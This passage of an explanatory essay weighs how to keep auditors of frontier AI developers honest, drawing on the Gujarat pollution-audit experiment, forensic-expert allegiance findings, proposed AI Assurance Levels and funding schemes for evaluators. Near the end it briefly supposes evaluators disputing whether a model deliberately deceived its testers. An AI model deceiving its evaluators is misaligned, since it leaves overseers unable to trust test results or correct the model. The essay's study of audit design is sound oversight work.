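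Illinois has gone further and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first American state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A legal duty stops a developer from declining an audit but doesn't by itself stop it from favouring a lenient auditor, as happened with Gujarat's compulsory audits. A yearly audit will also miss some models unless it covers everything the company released or used internally since the previous audit.

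Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body in July 2026. He modelled it on FINRA, which American brokers fund to oversee themselves under government supervision. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later required for deployment in the United States. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). OpenAI was also supporting a bill in the House of Representatives that would require developers to accept outside evaluators inside the company.

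Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They want safety standards to be written using only non-industry money. Developers could pay for shared testing tools, but public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. The three authors would also tie each developer's funding to several years of guaranteed access, including to unreleased models, so that the developer could not quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

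Brundage and colleagues focus on what an auditor would be able to conclude. They define four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly judges a particular system. | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | The auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company. | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
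| 3 | The auditor takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted. | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. | Not yet feasible |

The levels would stop a company from presenting a few days of testing as a full audit. But a higher level doesn't make an auditor more honest. Gujarat's auditors could visit the factories and measure the pollution themselves, and they still reported false numbers. Brundage and colleagues treat independence as a separate requirement. They call for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors, and a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent study of ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. Several of them work for METR, Transluce or Apollo Research, which already evaluate AI models and could gain from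 a larger market for audits.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The Gujarat experiment supports random assignment, pooled fees, repeat checks and accuracy bonuses when used together. Each would need some changes for AI.

Random assignment is harder when there are few auditors. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked for the factories, whereas only a handful of groups can test a frontier model for biological or hacking risks. Still, if the auditor were chosen at random from three qualified groups, none of them could win the contract by being lenient. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to get to know a client, which would suit AI companies.

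Paying evaluators from a central pool would remove their financial dependence on a particular client. In Accenture's case, the pool would have to replace the promotion contract too, because a neutral audit fee wouldn't make the firm independent of a client that pays it more for other work. A pool wouldn't help METR, which already refuses the companies' money but needs access to their models. The equivalent reform for METR is a right to test models, with developers unable to revoke it after an unfavourable report.

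Repeat checks need more care with AI than with pollution. The engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods as the auditor, so a large and consistent difference suggested that the auditor had been dishonest. But two AI evaluators may get different results because one wrote a better prompt. A checking team should run a random sample of the tests twice, first with the original evaluator's exact settings and then with settings the team chooses. The first run would show whether the reported result was accurate, and the second whether the original evaluator had tried hard enough.

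No one can repeat a judgment in the same way. If an evaluator finds a developer's safety argument convincing, a second reviewer who disagrees only adds another opinion. This limit is serious because the forensic experts shifted most on the test that depended on judgment. The remedy with the best evidence is therefore most effective on the kind of work that allegiance probably affects least.

The effect of an honest report also depends on what happens after it. The worst polluters in Gujarat had reason to clean up because the state might cut off their electricity. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other measures, such as a duty to fix the problems testers find. Under the September accord, a developer could receive an accurate and alarming audit and release the model anyway.

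Three other popular ideas remain untested by these experiments:

- **Rival auditors.** No factory in Gujarat had two auditors arguing about the same reading. Economic theory suggests that opposed advocates search harder than one neutral investigator, but the forensic experiment suggests that giving them sides would also change how they read what they find. Elon Musk has proposed that American and Chinese developers test each other's models. A competitor would be keen to find flaws, but it might also exaggerate them, copy what it saw or agree to go easy on a company that will soon be testing its own model.
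- **Rewards for finding flaws.** The bonus in Gujarat rewarded readings that matched the engineers', not violations. An auditor paid for each violation would have had a reason to invent them. An AI panel could reduce this danger by paying only for flaws that another team reproduces.
- **Public dissent.** Gujarat's auditors reported to the factory and the state, so the experiment can't show whether publishing a minority opinion would make anyone more honest. It might help when members of an audit team disagree about the same evidence. But a dissenter who will need the developer's permission next year may prefer to keep quiet.

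### Do opposed biases cancel?

The forensic experiment gives a rough idea of what a panel gains by hearing both sides. The average gap on the PCL-R was about three points and the largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations, which suggests that scores within each group typically varied by about 3.5 points. If a neutral average would be correct and each side's experts average 1.5 points away from it in opposite directions, a panel that hears one expert has a typical error of about 3.8 points. Taking the midpoint between two opposed experts cancels the biases and reduces the typical error to about 2.5 points.

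Opposed experts do more than add noise, but the average of two neutral experts would also typically be off by 2.5 points. On these assumptions, the improvement comes from removing the bias and averaging two opinions, so a panel that can find two neutral experts doesn't need partisan ones. If only one side's experts were biased, by the full three points, the midpoint would still be biased by 1.5 points. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no neutral group.

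Biases that point in the same direction don't cancel. Suppose a model can break into 40% of a set of practice networks. If an evaluator who wants the developer's next contract reports 30% and one who works for a competitor reports 50%, the midpoint is correct. But if both evaluators need the developer's goodwill, both may report 30%, and the panel would be just as wrong as if it had heard only one of them. If every evaluator shared an exaggerated fear of AI, the panel's estimate would be too high.

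Many findings also have no midpoint that a panel could adopt as a compromise. When one expert calls a model safe to release and the other calls it dangerous, the panel should make both answer the smaller questions behind their verdicts. If they agree on how often each behavior occurred and disagree only on whether the model meant to deceive its testers, allegiance is most likely to matter on the question of intent.

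The panel could then ask other specialists to rate the disputed transcripts without telling them who commissioned the work or which party submitted each one. These raters might still have opinions about AI, and they might guess who was paying. But the panel can avoid telling them which side they are on, and the forensic experts' scores shifted after a lawyer told them that.
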